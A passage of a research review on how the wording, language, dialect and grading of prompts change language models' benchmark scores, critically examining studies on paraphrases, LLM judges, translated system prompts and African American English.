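Thakur and colleagues put more effort into checking their rewordings. One language model wrote them, and a second judged whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. A rewording that changes "30 minutes" to "half an hour" passes this check, but one that changes "8 days" to "72 hours" fails. A third model graded the answers. The study tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks.

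The researchers recorded which of 32 types of rewording produced each version, so they could attribute every gained or lost correct answer to a type. The types changed the style, names, tone or organisation of the problem. Splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% of the answers that had been correct on the original wording wrong, while adding whitespace made 11.7% wrong. Rewriting the problem in the style of a computer program made 41.2% of the correct answers wrong, but also made 21.6% of the wrong answers correct.

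In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) used models trained on different types of paraphrase to rewrite instructions, and also reports gains, averaging about 6% in summarisation, text completion and writing titles.

Thakur and colleagues report each model's accuracy on the original problems, along with a "worst" and a "best" accuracy. The "worst" accuracy is the share of problems the model solves in the original and every reworded version, and the "best" is the share it solves in at least one version. The table shows some of their results on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of originally solved problems that the model gets wrong in at least one rewording.

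| Model | Worst | Original wording | Best | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose many more correct answers than they gain when prompts are reworded. Much of this gap comes from their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose far more. The stronger models in the table lose a smaller share of their correct answers than the weaker ones, so they are more robust by that measure.

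The gap between the worst and best scores also grows with the number of versions tested. If a model had a 97% chance of solving each of 21 versions of a problem, independently of the others, it would solve all 21 only 53% of the time. If it guessed at random among four options each time, it would almost certainly be right at least once. The worst score is therefore useful mainly to someone who needs a model that succeeds on every wording.

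Some of the rewordings may also be faulty. The paper's opening example gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. One rewording turns the problem into a series of questions, and the printed excerpt contains none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which counted as an error. If the full version also leaves out the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the check failed. Rewordings of this type caused the most errors, so mistakes like this could affect the results a lot.

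The results also depended on which models did the checking and grading. On average, at least one rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 45.9% of problems in the main set-up, but on 36.2% when Mistral-Large did both jobs. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed. Thakur and colleagues did not compare the checking and grading models' judgements with people's, and they call this the most important open question about their exact figures.

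### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Some multiple-choice templates label the options with letters and others with numbers, and several ask for a particular sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. The researchers scored most of the benchmarks both with conventional rules and with an LLM judge that compared the reply with the correct answer.

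When the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answer options on ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% (the rate expected from guessing among four options) to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge read its written replies, the mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma-2 could evidently answer the questions under every template, but comparing probabilities under some of them underestimated its ability.

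The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. On ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking still depended on the template. A judge wasn't necessary for the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional rules already recognise equivalent expressions and the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

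This probably explains part of the older findings. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the same family that Sclar and colleagues tested, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun the earlier tasks. Also, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model writes nothing under probability scoring, while the judge grades a full reply in which the model may work through the question first. Some of the improvement could come from working through the question in writing rather than from fairer grading.

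Even with good grading, some answers still switched between right and wrong when the template changed. Three students graded the replies of one model per benchmark to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, although the models chose their words without deliberate randomness. The share of questions with consistent results was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

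Hua and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a model's average score can stay almost constant while some of its answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes mostly don't matter for comparing models on a leaderboard, but they can affect a person who asks a question once and sees only one of the possible answers.

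### The judge's own prompt

Replacing rigid rules with an LLM judge adds another prompt whose wording could affect the score. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took existing judge prompts and wrote four rewordings of each. Three annotators rated pairs of these prompts as largely equivalent tasks. Five judge models then graded the same material from 12 datasets using each version.

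The researchers measured agreement between the grades with Fleiss' κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.89 when a judge model ran five times with the same prompt, and 0.80 when people graded with the different versions as their instructions. When judge models used the different versions, κ averaged about 0.4 across types of grading, though the text of the paper also gives a lower overall figure of 0.24. Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the models judged whether the evidence supported an answer. It was 0.47 for the correctness of answers and 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended replies.

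The judge used by Hua and colleagues was not necessarily as unstable, because it only had to decide whether a reply matched the correct answer. Subasic and colleagues' correctness prompts asked for a grade from 1 to 5, and Fleiss' κ counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement. Hua and colleagues also compared their judge with the human graders and found close agreement on most benchmarks, though less on NarrativeQA, which asks open questions about stories. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

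Rewording the judge's prompt can still change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had four models answer questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, and graded the answers with five versions of the correctness prompt. Between versions, 43.3% of the models' rank positions changed, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. But the ranking never changed in one set of dialogues, even though open-ended grading had some of the lowest agreement on individual grades. With only four models and 100 answers per run, small differences in grading can easily reorder models of similar ability.

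Within a single experiment, a judge with a fixed prompt is still a reasonable choice, because a judge that is slightly too strict is usually too strict with the replies to every prompt variant. The comparison would be skewed if one variant produced replies in a style that the judge tends to score lower. The risk is greater when comparing scores from two laboratories whose judges have different instructions, because the scores could differ even if the models' prompts were identical.

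Subasic and colleagues suggest grading each answer with several versions of the judge prompt. On three datasets, they kept a grade only if more than half of the five versions agreed on it. These grades correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default prompt alone. But this leaves out answers without a majority grade, which are probably the hard ones. When the researchers used the average grade for those answers, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.61. They note that part of the gain may come simply from judging each answer several times, which they did not test separately.

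### Whether the rewordings keep the meaning

All these experiments assume that the rewording leaves the task unchanged. This is hard to guarantee, because whether two sentences mean the same thing can depend on context. Wahle gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are interchangeable in many conversations, but not if the question is about breeds.

Rewording a medical question can accidentally change its meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. One condition replaced medical terms with synonyms chosen by a program, and another changed the sentence structure. The program correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it also replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the name of the instrument.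 If a model gets a question with that substitution wrong, the error in the wording may be the only reason.

Alkaeed concludes that medical models are not inherently safe and that rewording can lead to dangerous advice, but the measured changes are much milder. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% on the original questions to 96.1% with synonyms and 94.2% with restructured sentences. Most of the other scores also fell by less than ten points. The scores measure how similar a reply is to the reference answer, or whether it is valid and follows the instructions. None is simply the percentage of correct answers. Alkaeed acknowledges that the similarity measures can miss a "not" that reverses a diagnosis. All five models are old, and two, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, were not designed to write answers. The study gives a reason to test medical systems with different wordings, but it doesn't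 show how often rewording would lead to harmful advice.

If the rewordings are equivalent, these experiments can show that a score depends on more than the ability it is supposed to measure. They don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose with its actual users, because programs wrote most of the rewordings, usually in fluent English, whereas real users leave out details and make spelling mistakes. The experiments also provide little evidence about system prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues and Hua and colleagues varied the task instructions, Lunardi and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues varied the questions, and none of them isolated the effect of the system prompt.

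### Differences between benchmark libraries

Evaluators unintentionally vary prompt wording when they choose different software, as in Epoch AI's comparison of four benchmark libraries. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cited Epoch AI's range of 74% to 80% for gpt-oss as evidence that results depend on the configuration, but did not mention that Epoch AI had found the differences statistically insignificant. However, such a small test could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

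The temperature varied too, so even a significant difference could not have been attributed to wording alone. The system prompt can also differ between models within a single library. OpenAI's simple-evals uses "You are a helpful assistant" for several older GPT models, a long system prompt for two Claude models and none for reasoning models. Anyone who compares models with this library's default settings is therefore also comparing system prompts.

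Differences in set-up have larger effects on agents. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, changed GPT-5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A new scaffold usually changes the tools as well as the prompt, so to measure the effect of wording, an evaluator would have to keep the tools the same and change only the text.

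## Experiments that translate the instructions or the system prompt

Translating a prompt changes it more than paraphrasing does, but most experiments have found only small differences in average scores between English instructions and instructions in the language of the questions. Some models and metrics are exceptions. A 2026 study of a coding agent's system prompt reports much larger effects on single instructions, but its evidence about what causes them is weak.

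### Crossing instruction language with question language

Many multilingual benchmarks translate the whole prompt at once. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave five commercial models the same requests in 23 languages. Each request included one to three instructions that can be checked, such as a word limit. The models followed instructions well in languages with plenty of digital text and tools, and notably less well in languages with little of either. These results help someone who wants to know how well a model will work in Zulu, but they don't help a developer decide whether to translate a system prompt, because every part of the prompt changed language together.

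Researchers can answer the developer's question with a crossed design, which pairs every instruction language with every question language. The scores in this example are invented.

| | English questions | Korean questions |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 80% | 68% |
| Korean instructions | 77% | 70% |

Translating the whole benchmark lowers the score by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. The other two cells explain the drop. Translating only the questions costs 12 points, and then translating the instructions too wins back 2. With English questions, however, Korean instructions cost 3 points. If S(i, q) is the score with instructions in language i and questions in language q, the benefit of matching the two languages is

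[S(K, K) − S(E, K)] − [S(K, E) − S(E, E)],

where K is Korean and E is English. Here it is 2 − (−3) = 5 points. Averaged over both sets of questions, Korean instructions change the score by only half a point, so a researcher who looked at that average alone would miss the benefit of matching.

Few experiments test every combination of instruction language and question language. Some translate only the instructions and keep the questions in one language. This is enough to choose a prompt for those questions, but it can't separate the benefit of matching the two languages from a general effect of the instruction language. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) comes closer. It uses English, French, German and Italian system prompts for a Swiss court assistant, so the system prompt can match the language of a request or differ from it.

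Translated questions can also test the wrong knowledge. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four models on Korean translations of MMLU questions and on questions from Korean professional exams. The two sets of scores were fairly close in medicine but much further apart in law, because the translated law questions are still about American law.

### English instructions or the language of the question

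*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 system prompts on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The questions were in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, and came from MMLU-Pro, MATH500 (500 hard mathematics problems) and UniMoral (questions that require moral judgements). The system prompt was always in English in one setting and in the language of the question in the other.

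The researchers used four metrics. Mean accuracy is the average over the five languages, and accuracy variance measures how much accuracy differs between them. Consistency is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all five languages, right or wrong. Length variance measures how much the average output length differs between languages.

| Metric | English system prompt | System prompt in the question's language |
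|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy variance | 0.0108 | 0.0100 |
| Consistency | 26.5% | 26.8% |
| Length variance (tokens squared) | 431,338 | 414,644 |

Matching the prompt's language to the question's was slightly better on every metric. The differences in the two variances were statistically significant but small. A variance of 0.0108 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points between languages, and a variance of 0.0100 to 10.0 points. Accuracy differed by about 0.6 points overall. The two settings are identical for English questions, so the average difference for the other four languages is about 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss marginal and point out that a single English prompt is easier to maintain.

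Hong and colleagues found larger differences for some models on two benchmarks. KMMLU-Redux has 2,587 questions from Korean technical qualification exams, and KMMLU-Pro has 2,822 from professional licensing exams. The researchers kept the questions in Korean and gave the instructions in either Korean or English. The table shows some of the results as relative changes, so QwQ 32B's drop of 6.9% on KMMLU-Redux is a loss of 4.7 percentage points.

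| Model | KMMLU-Redux, English instructions | KMMLU-Redux, Korean instructions | Relative change | Relative change on KMMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.80% | 76.17% | +0.5% | −0.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.51% | 75.38% | −4.0% | −1.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 67.34% | 62.66% | −6.9% | −6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.58% | 72.52% | −7.0% | −16.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.49% | 45.03% | −33.3% | −50.6% |

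These figures can't show that English instructions are better in general, because Hong and colleagues published the comparison only for the 11 models with a higher average score under English. Korean instructions were the default, and they tried English ones after noticing that some reasoning models did worse in Korean. A model that does equally well with either language would have had about an even chance of being included, and if it was, its English score would have been higher by luck. This may be what happened with o4-mini, whose average over both benchmarks was only about 0.1 points higher with English instructions.

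The biggest drops are probably due partly to failures in answer extraction. Hong and colleagues report that the Llama 4 models ended their replies with "The best answer is" even when the Korean prompt specified a different format. An extractor written for the Korean format could have missed many correct answers. A few lines of Korean instructions are unlikely to have halved Llama 4 Scout's ability to answer Korean exam questions. The drops for QwQ 32B are harder to dismiss, because they are similar on both benchmarks and too large to be chance.

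*Is Translation All You Need?* (2024) proposed that models trained mainly on English do better with prompts translated into English, while models with a different main language benefit from native-language prompts, especially on tasks tied to a culture. The Korean results don't fully fit this, because two of the models that did better with English instructions were EXAONE Deep models from LG, a Korean company. The smaller one scored 9.3% lower on KMMLU-Redux with Korean instructions. Developers may train reasoning largely on English text even when they want a model to be good at Korean, but the Korean study did not test this.

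On other tasks, the language of the instructions has usually mattered less than other parts of the prompt. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translate news between Spanish and Chinese and found no meaningful difference between prompt languages. Explaining the purpose of the translation mattered much more. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) tested models that call software tools, separately varying the language of the user's request, the tool descriptions and the system prompt. Using Arabic lowered accuracy in all three places, but by far the least in the system prompt.

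Training can also remove the effect. *mEdIT* (2024) trained text-editing models with instructions in English, in the language of the text, or in a random language, and found no significant difference in performance.

### Metrics that favour different languages

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested whether models understand sentences that look like nonsense but have a hidden point, such as "I'm good at everything except what I can't do." Their dataset has 1,200 texts in six languages, and half are examples of this humour. The models had to recognise it, label its type, explain it, and choose the right explanation from a list. The researchers wrote three prompts for each task and compared the English and Mandarin versions of each prompt.

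The written explanations received two scores. One was BERTScore, which uses a language model's representation of each word to measure how similar the words of a reply are to those of a reference text. The other was a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4.1. Every model had a higher BERTScore with English prompts, but GPT-4.1 tended to give higher ratings to the explanations written under Mandarin prompts. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

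| Task and metric | English prompt | Mandarin prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, BERTScore | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Explanation, rating by GPT-4.1 | 2.64 | 3.08 |
| Choosing an explanation, easy version | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| Choosing an explanation, hard version | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Recognising the humour | 65.0% | 78.8% |

BERTScore fell by 21 points while GPT-4.1's rating improved, which suggests that the model often replied in Mandarin while the reference explanations were in English. This mismatch would lower BERTScore, but GPT-4.1 could read both languages. Wang and colleagues give a related explanation, that English prompts lead to more word overlap with the references.

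They also suggest that English may be a better internal language for complex reasoning, because English prompts helped on the multiple-choice task. But that advantage doesn't hold even within one model family, since the larger Qwen3-14B did better with Mandarin prompts on the hard version. It scored 45.8% with English prompts and 47.9% with Mandarin in one set of the paper's figures, and 46.7% and 51.7% in the other.

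In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing every combination of prompt language and dataset language, using two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their benchmark, CEDAR, describes situations in seven languages and asks which of 14 emotions a person would feel. Native speakers of each language chose the correct answers, so the same situation can have different answers in Japanese and Spanish.

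English prompts generally gave the best results for both models, and matching the languages brought no reliable gain. One would expect matching to help most here, because a Japanese prompt is another cue that the answer should reflect Japanese reactions. On the Japanese items with images, Gemma scored 30.5% with Japanese prompts, 44.1% with English prompts and 39.3% with Arabic ones. There are 400 such items, so the gap between Japanese and English is about four standard errors, even without allowing for the fact that both prompts used the same questions.

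Dai and colleagues suggest that matching languages might strengthen cultural stereotypes in the model, and that models may rely on English to reason. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. If the translated prompt also lists the emotions, the Japanese words for "awe" or "contentment" may cover slightly different feelings from the English ones, and a model could identify the right reaction but pick the wrong label. Running the Japanese prompt with English labels would test this.

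### The contents of a multilingual system prompt

Zhang and colleagues also studied which kinds of system prompt content help across languages. They built their 1,000 prompts by randomly combining up to 30 short components from a collection of 10,000 in ten categories. A component might give the model a role ("You are a mathematician"), ask it to think step by step, or claim that the fate of the world depends on the answer. They then used a regression to estimate how each category affected the four metrics.

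| Component category | Effect on mean accuracy | Effect on consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.026 | +0.029 |
| Emotional appeal | +0.021 | +0.032 |
| Scenario with high stakes | +0.012 | +0.020 |
| Good qualities ("You are smart") | +0.006 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Role | −0.015 | −0.030 |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing the question first | −0.021 | −0.027 |
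| Writing style | −0.047 | −0.049 |
| Which languages to use | −0.122 | −0.168 |

The effects on accuracy variance (not shown) are several times larger than the variances themselves, so the regression probably used rescaled metrics. The numbers are therefore better for comparing categories than for predicting a change in percentage points. Because the researchers combined the components at random, the differences between categories are probably real effects for these models. But each category's effect is an average over about a thousand sentences, and some may work much better than others.

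Instructions about which languages to use did by far the most harm. They range from a harmless request to answer in the language of the question to an instruction to translate the question into several languages and combine the insights. Zhang and colleagues found that these instructions often distorted the meaning when the model switched languages. The average for the whole category is not evidence that asking for replies in the user's language would hurt.

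They then used an automatic search to improve the prompts. They trained a small model to predict the four metrics from a prompt's text, and the search used these predictions to select better combinations over 25 steps. The objective gave half the weight to accuracy, a quarter to low accuracy variance, and an eighth each to consistency and low length variance. The search covered only English system prompts because of the computing it required.

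Average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 62.1% for Qwen, from 37.6% to 41.6% for Llama and from 61.4% to 69.8% for Gemma. But Gemma's accuracy on the moral questions fell from 66.9% to 64.0%, and Llama's accuracy on MATH500 varied more between languages than before.

These gains are relative to the average random prompt, which is a weak baseline because many random prompts contain distracting instructions, such as answering like Shakespeare. Some of the improvement must come from leaving those out. The search did more than remove distractions, since the optimised prompts were often more accurate than the best of the 1,000 random ones. But the study doesn't compare them with an empty system prompt or a single request to reason step by step, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain over a sensible short prompt.

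The optimised prompts, though written in English, also reduced the number of reasoning steps in English. The average reply to a French question contained about one English step under random prompts and 0.06 under optimised prompts. For Hindi questions, the average fell from 1.6 to 0.8. An English system prompt therefore doesn't necessarily make a model reason in English.

The best prompts also varied with model size. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts separately for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The rank correlation was 0.70 between the 7B and 14B models but only 0.25 between the 1.5B and 32B models. They chose small models for the main experiments partly because these are sensitive to wording, so the effects may be smaller in larger models.

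### A coding agent's system prompt in four languages

The studies so far mostly measured whether models answered correctly, but *Imperative Interference* (Mason, 2026) measured whether they follow the individual instructions in a long system prompt. Mason divided the prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks. Removing 34 of them would have broken the agent's tools or security rules, so the experiments tested only the other 22. Mason used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish, instructing it to leave tool names in English and keep the commanding tone.

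Mason wrote one probe for each of the 22 blocks. Each probe has an English user message that gives the model an opportunity to obey or break the instruction, and a rule for scoring the reply from 0 to 1. Some rules check for forbidden content, such as emoji, or for length. For others, the tested model judges its own reply. Four models answered each probe three times at temperature 0. The table shows their average adherence.

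| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three models did best with the English prompt, while Mistral's model did best in Mandarin and worst in English. With 22 probes, going from perfect adherence to none on a single instruction lowers a model's average by 0.045. DeepSeek's scores differ by less than that across all four languages, and Haiku's drop from English to Spanish equals between two and three such failures.

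The results for single instructions vary much more. One instruction tells the agent not to use its to-do list tool while committing code. Haiku scored 1.00 on it in English and 0.00 in Mandarin. The paper first reports the opposite for Gemini, 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin, but later reports that Gemini scored 0.00 on the same instruction in every language and version. Only the difference between languages for Haiku is therefore clear.

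Mason next removed the blocks one at a time and measured the change in Haiku's overall adherence. Every removal lowered adherence in English, but most raised it in Spanish, so Mason calls the instructions cooperative in English and competitive in Spanish. For example, removing the block that forbids time estimates changed adherence by −0.140 in English and +0.078 in Spanish. When Mason removed pairs of blocks, the average effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish.

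The Mandarin prompt has only 43% as many characters as the English one, so its brevity might have explained why the models behaved alike. Mason tested this by adding neutral filler until the lengths matched. The variance between models should have risen if brevity were the cause, but it fell slightly, from 0.119 to 0.104.

Mason favors an explanation based on register, in which a command such as "NEVER use this tool" has a different social force in different languages. A series of commands in English seems to come from one authority, whereas the same commands in Spanish seem to compete with each other. A statement of fact, such as "this tool: disabled", would avoid the problem because it isn't an order.

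To test this, Mason rewrote the block about committing code as a flat list of what is disabled and what is required. The variance of the block's score between languages, averaged over the four models, fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029 (p = 0.029). Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00. A different rewrite, with a compact list in brackets, reduced the variance by 38%, which was not statistically significant.

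Mason then rewrote three Spanish commands as statements and repeated the removal of pairs with Haiku. The average effect changed from competitive to cooperative, and the number of probes with a competitive effect fell from seven to four. Mason had not rewritten three of the blocks that became cooperative. Mason considers this the strongest evidence for the paper's theory, because it suggests that each command makes the others harder to follow.

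### Whether register is the cause

The rewrite of the block about committing code changed its structure as well as its register. The original describes a procedure with conditions attached, and the new version is a list in which each item makes sense by itself. The clearer structure could explain the improvement even if commands and statements work equally well. The paper's own classification gives this explanation some support. "Procedural" instructions vary 2.9 times as much between languages as "declarative" ones, and the paper's examples of declarative instructions, "Do X" and "Don't do X", are commands. A better test would keep the list and change only the wording of its items, for instance from "Do not use the to-do tool" to "The to-do tool is disabled".

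Translation mistakes explain some of the largest changes. One block tells the agent to delegate complex analysis to a tool called Explore. The Spanish translation turned the name into the ordinary verb "explorar", and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. This probe accounts for about 30% of Haiku's average drop from English to Spanish. In another block, the Mandarin translation bolded the word for "prefer", which isn't bold in the English version, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Neither change is evidence about the social force of commands. No native speaker checked the translations, and Mason acknowledges that errors in them could explain some of the findings.

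Adding the filler text to the Mandarin prompt lowered Haiku's score on the Explore instruction from 1.00 to 0.28, almost as much as the Spanish translation did. Haiku's behaviour on some probes evidently depends on prompt details unrelated to register, so a large change after a rewrite is not enough to identify the cause.

The removal experiments are also less conclusive than the contrast between cooperation and competition suggests. Haiku started at 0.853 in English and 0.736 in Spanish, so its score had more room to fall in English and more room to rise in Spanish. If all the removals share one baseline, as seems likely, a baseline that was too high by chance would make every block look helpful, and one that was too low would make blocks look harmful. The average Spanish effect for pairs, +0.010, is close to zero. Across blocks, the correlation between the English and Spanish effects was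 −0.27, which is not statistically significant with 22 blocks. Mason did not test whether the two languages' effects differ by more than chance.

Selection could exaggerate the effect of the rewrites. Mason chose the three Spanish blocks because their competitive effects were the strongest, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again. Repeating the experiment with the original Spanish prompt would have shown how much the effects change without any rewrite. The counts of competitive probes also suggest that not every change was toward cooperation. Two of the rewritten blocks and three others became cooperative, which would leave two of the original seven competitive. The paper reports four, so two other probes must have become competitive, if it counts every positive effect as competitive.

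Three trials per probe are too few to settle these doubts, and at a temperature of 0 the trials may be almost identical. Each instruction also has only one user message, so a score of 0 may reflect how the model responds to that message rather than how it handles the instruction in general. The number of self-judged probes is unclear, since it is seven of 22 in the paper's methods and limitations sections but 18 in a note on costs. If it is 18, most of the scores come from the model grading its own responses.

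Mason's results show that translating a system prompt can break particular instructions while the average barely changes, but they don't establish that the imperative mood is responsible. All the removal experiments used Haiku, and all the results come from one system prompt. No replication appears to have been published. A useful replication would use professional translators, several user messages for each instruction and a separate judge, and would vary register and structure independently.

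### Checking the translations

Translation errors can affect every experiment in this section, and they don't always lower the score, as the added bold type in the Mandarin prompt shows. Zhang and colleagues found so many errors in existing Chinese and Hindi versions of their benchmarks that they translated the questions again with Google Translate. Three proficient speakers each checked 50 random examples and found no major mistakes, but finding none in 50 examples is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. An undetected mistake matters more in a system prompt than in a single question, because the system prompt applies to every item.

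Liu and colleagues had more reason to translate carefully, because a small error in an instruction could change what counts as following it. Professional translators who were native speakers translated the 47 types of instruction. Language models translated the 795 requests, and native speakers corrected the translations. The scoring program also allows for differences between languages, such as Bengali numerals and the wide punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese.

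Another check is back-translation, in which a translator or program turns the translated text back into English to compare it with the original. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice written in a language with advice written under a persona linked to that language. It repeated its analysis using only prompts whose back-translations were at least 95% similar to the originals. Of 60 differences, 59 kept their direction, so translation errors probably did not cause the main results. The filter kept 463 prompts in Spanish but only 139 in Japanese, so such a check can affect languages unevenly. Back-translation can also miss a change in tone or emphasis. For example, a translation that weakens "you must" to "you should" may still come back as "you must".

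Even an accurate translation can sound unnatural. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found features typical of translated text in the output of language models, especially in languages other than English. Comparing an English prompt written by a person with a machine-translated Spanish one therefore partly means comparing natural with unnatural writing. Asking a Spanish speaker to write the same instructions from scratch would avoid this, but the two prompts might then differ in content.

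These problems are likely to be worse in languages with little training text, where machine translation is less reliable and reviewers are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested system prompts in five of the world's most widely spoken languages, and Mason used four of the same languages, so their results are weak evidence about a system prompt in Zulu or Latin. An evaluator testing such a prompt could also give the model an English back-translation of it. If adherence or accuracy falls with the back-translation too, the translation has probably lost part of the meaning, and the drop is not evidence that the model reads Zulu or Latin badly.

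## Experiments on dialect, tone and writing style

People who share a language word their requests differently depending on where they grew up, how polite they are and how carefully they type. Most experiments on this variation change the user message but not the system prompt. In one of the main studies, speakers of a dialect wrote the variants, but in most of the others a language model did, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in the score came from the dialect or from the model's imitation of it.

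### African American English in reasoning tests

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar, which allows, for example, "she happy" for "she is happy". Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven benchmarks of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. GPT-4o flagged possible mistakes, but people decided whether a version had to be redone.

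Average accuracy across 13 models fell from 59.7% on the original problems to 52.9% on the AAVE versions. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the change in log-odds, calculated from the scores, which allows a fairer comparison between models with different accuracy on the original problems.

| Model | Original | AAVE | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
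|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | −7.2 | −0.28 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | −6.7 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 | −0.68 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | −4.3 | −0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 | −0.41 |
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 | −0.25 |

OpenAI's o1, the only model in the study trained to reason at length before answering, lost just 2.6 points, but it made few errors to begin with. In log-odds, its drop is about as large as those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the small point loss isn't good evidence of progress. The tests date from late 2024, so they can't show whether current models have narrowed the gap.

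A single benchmark, AsyncHow, accounts for 80% of GPT-4o's large drop. It asks how long a plan takes when some steps can run in parallel. GPT-4o solved about 188 of its 240 problems in the original wording and 75 in AAVE. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it solved about 183 and 159. Perhaps, without that instruction, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for the standard English prompts but answered the AAVE versions directly. If so, AAVE speakers would still get worse answers, but a one-line instruction could fix much of the problem.

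Part of the average gap may also come from the rewording itself. The main comparison is between the AAVE versions and the original text, and Lunardi and colleagues found that even paraphrases in standard English usually lowered scores. Comparing the AAVE versions with standard English paraphrases by the same writers would separate the effect of dialect from that of rewording.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert questions into African American English. They also found less accurate answers, along with simpler explanations. The gaps were widest in the social sciences and humanities. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, although they produced the dialect in different ways.

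### Indian English, slang and typing errors

There is less evidence on other Englishes. *PARSE*, a master's thesis by Lacalamita (2026), cites work by Ryan and colleagues on how well models recognise what speakers of American, Nigerian and Indian English want in a dialogue. The gap between the dialects was about 1% before alignment (the training that fits a model to human preferences) and as much as 17.1% afterwards. Alignment improved performance overall but helped most with American English.

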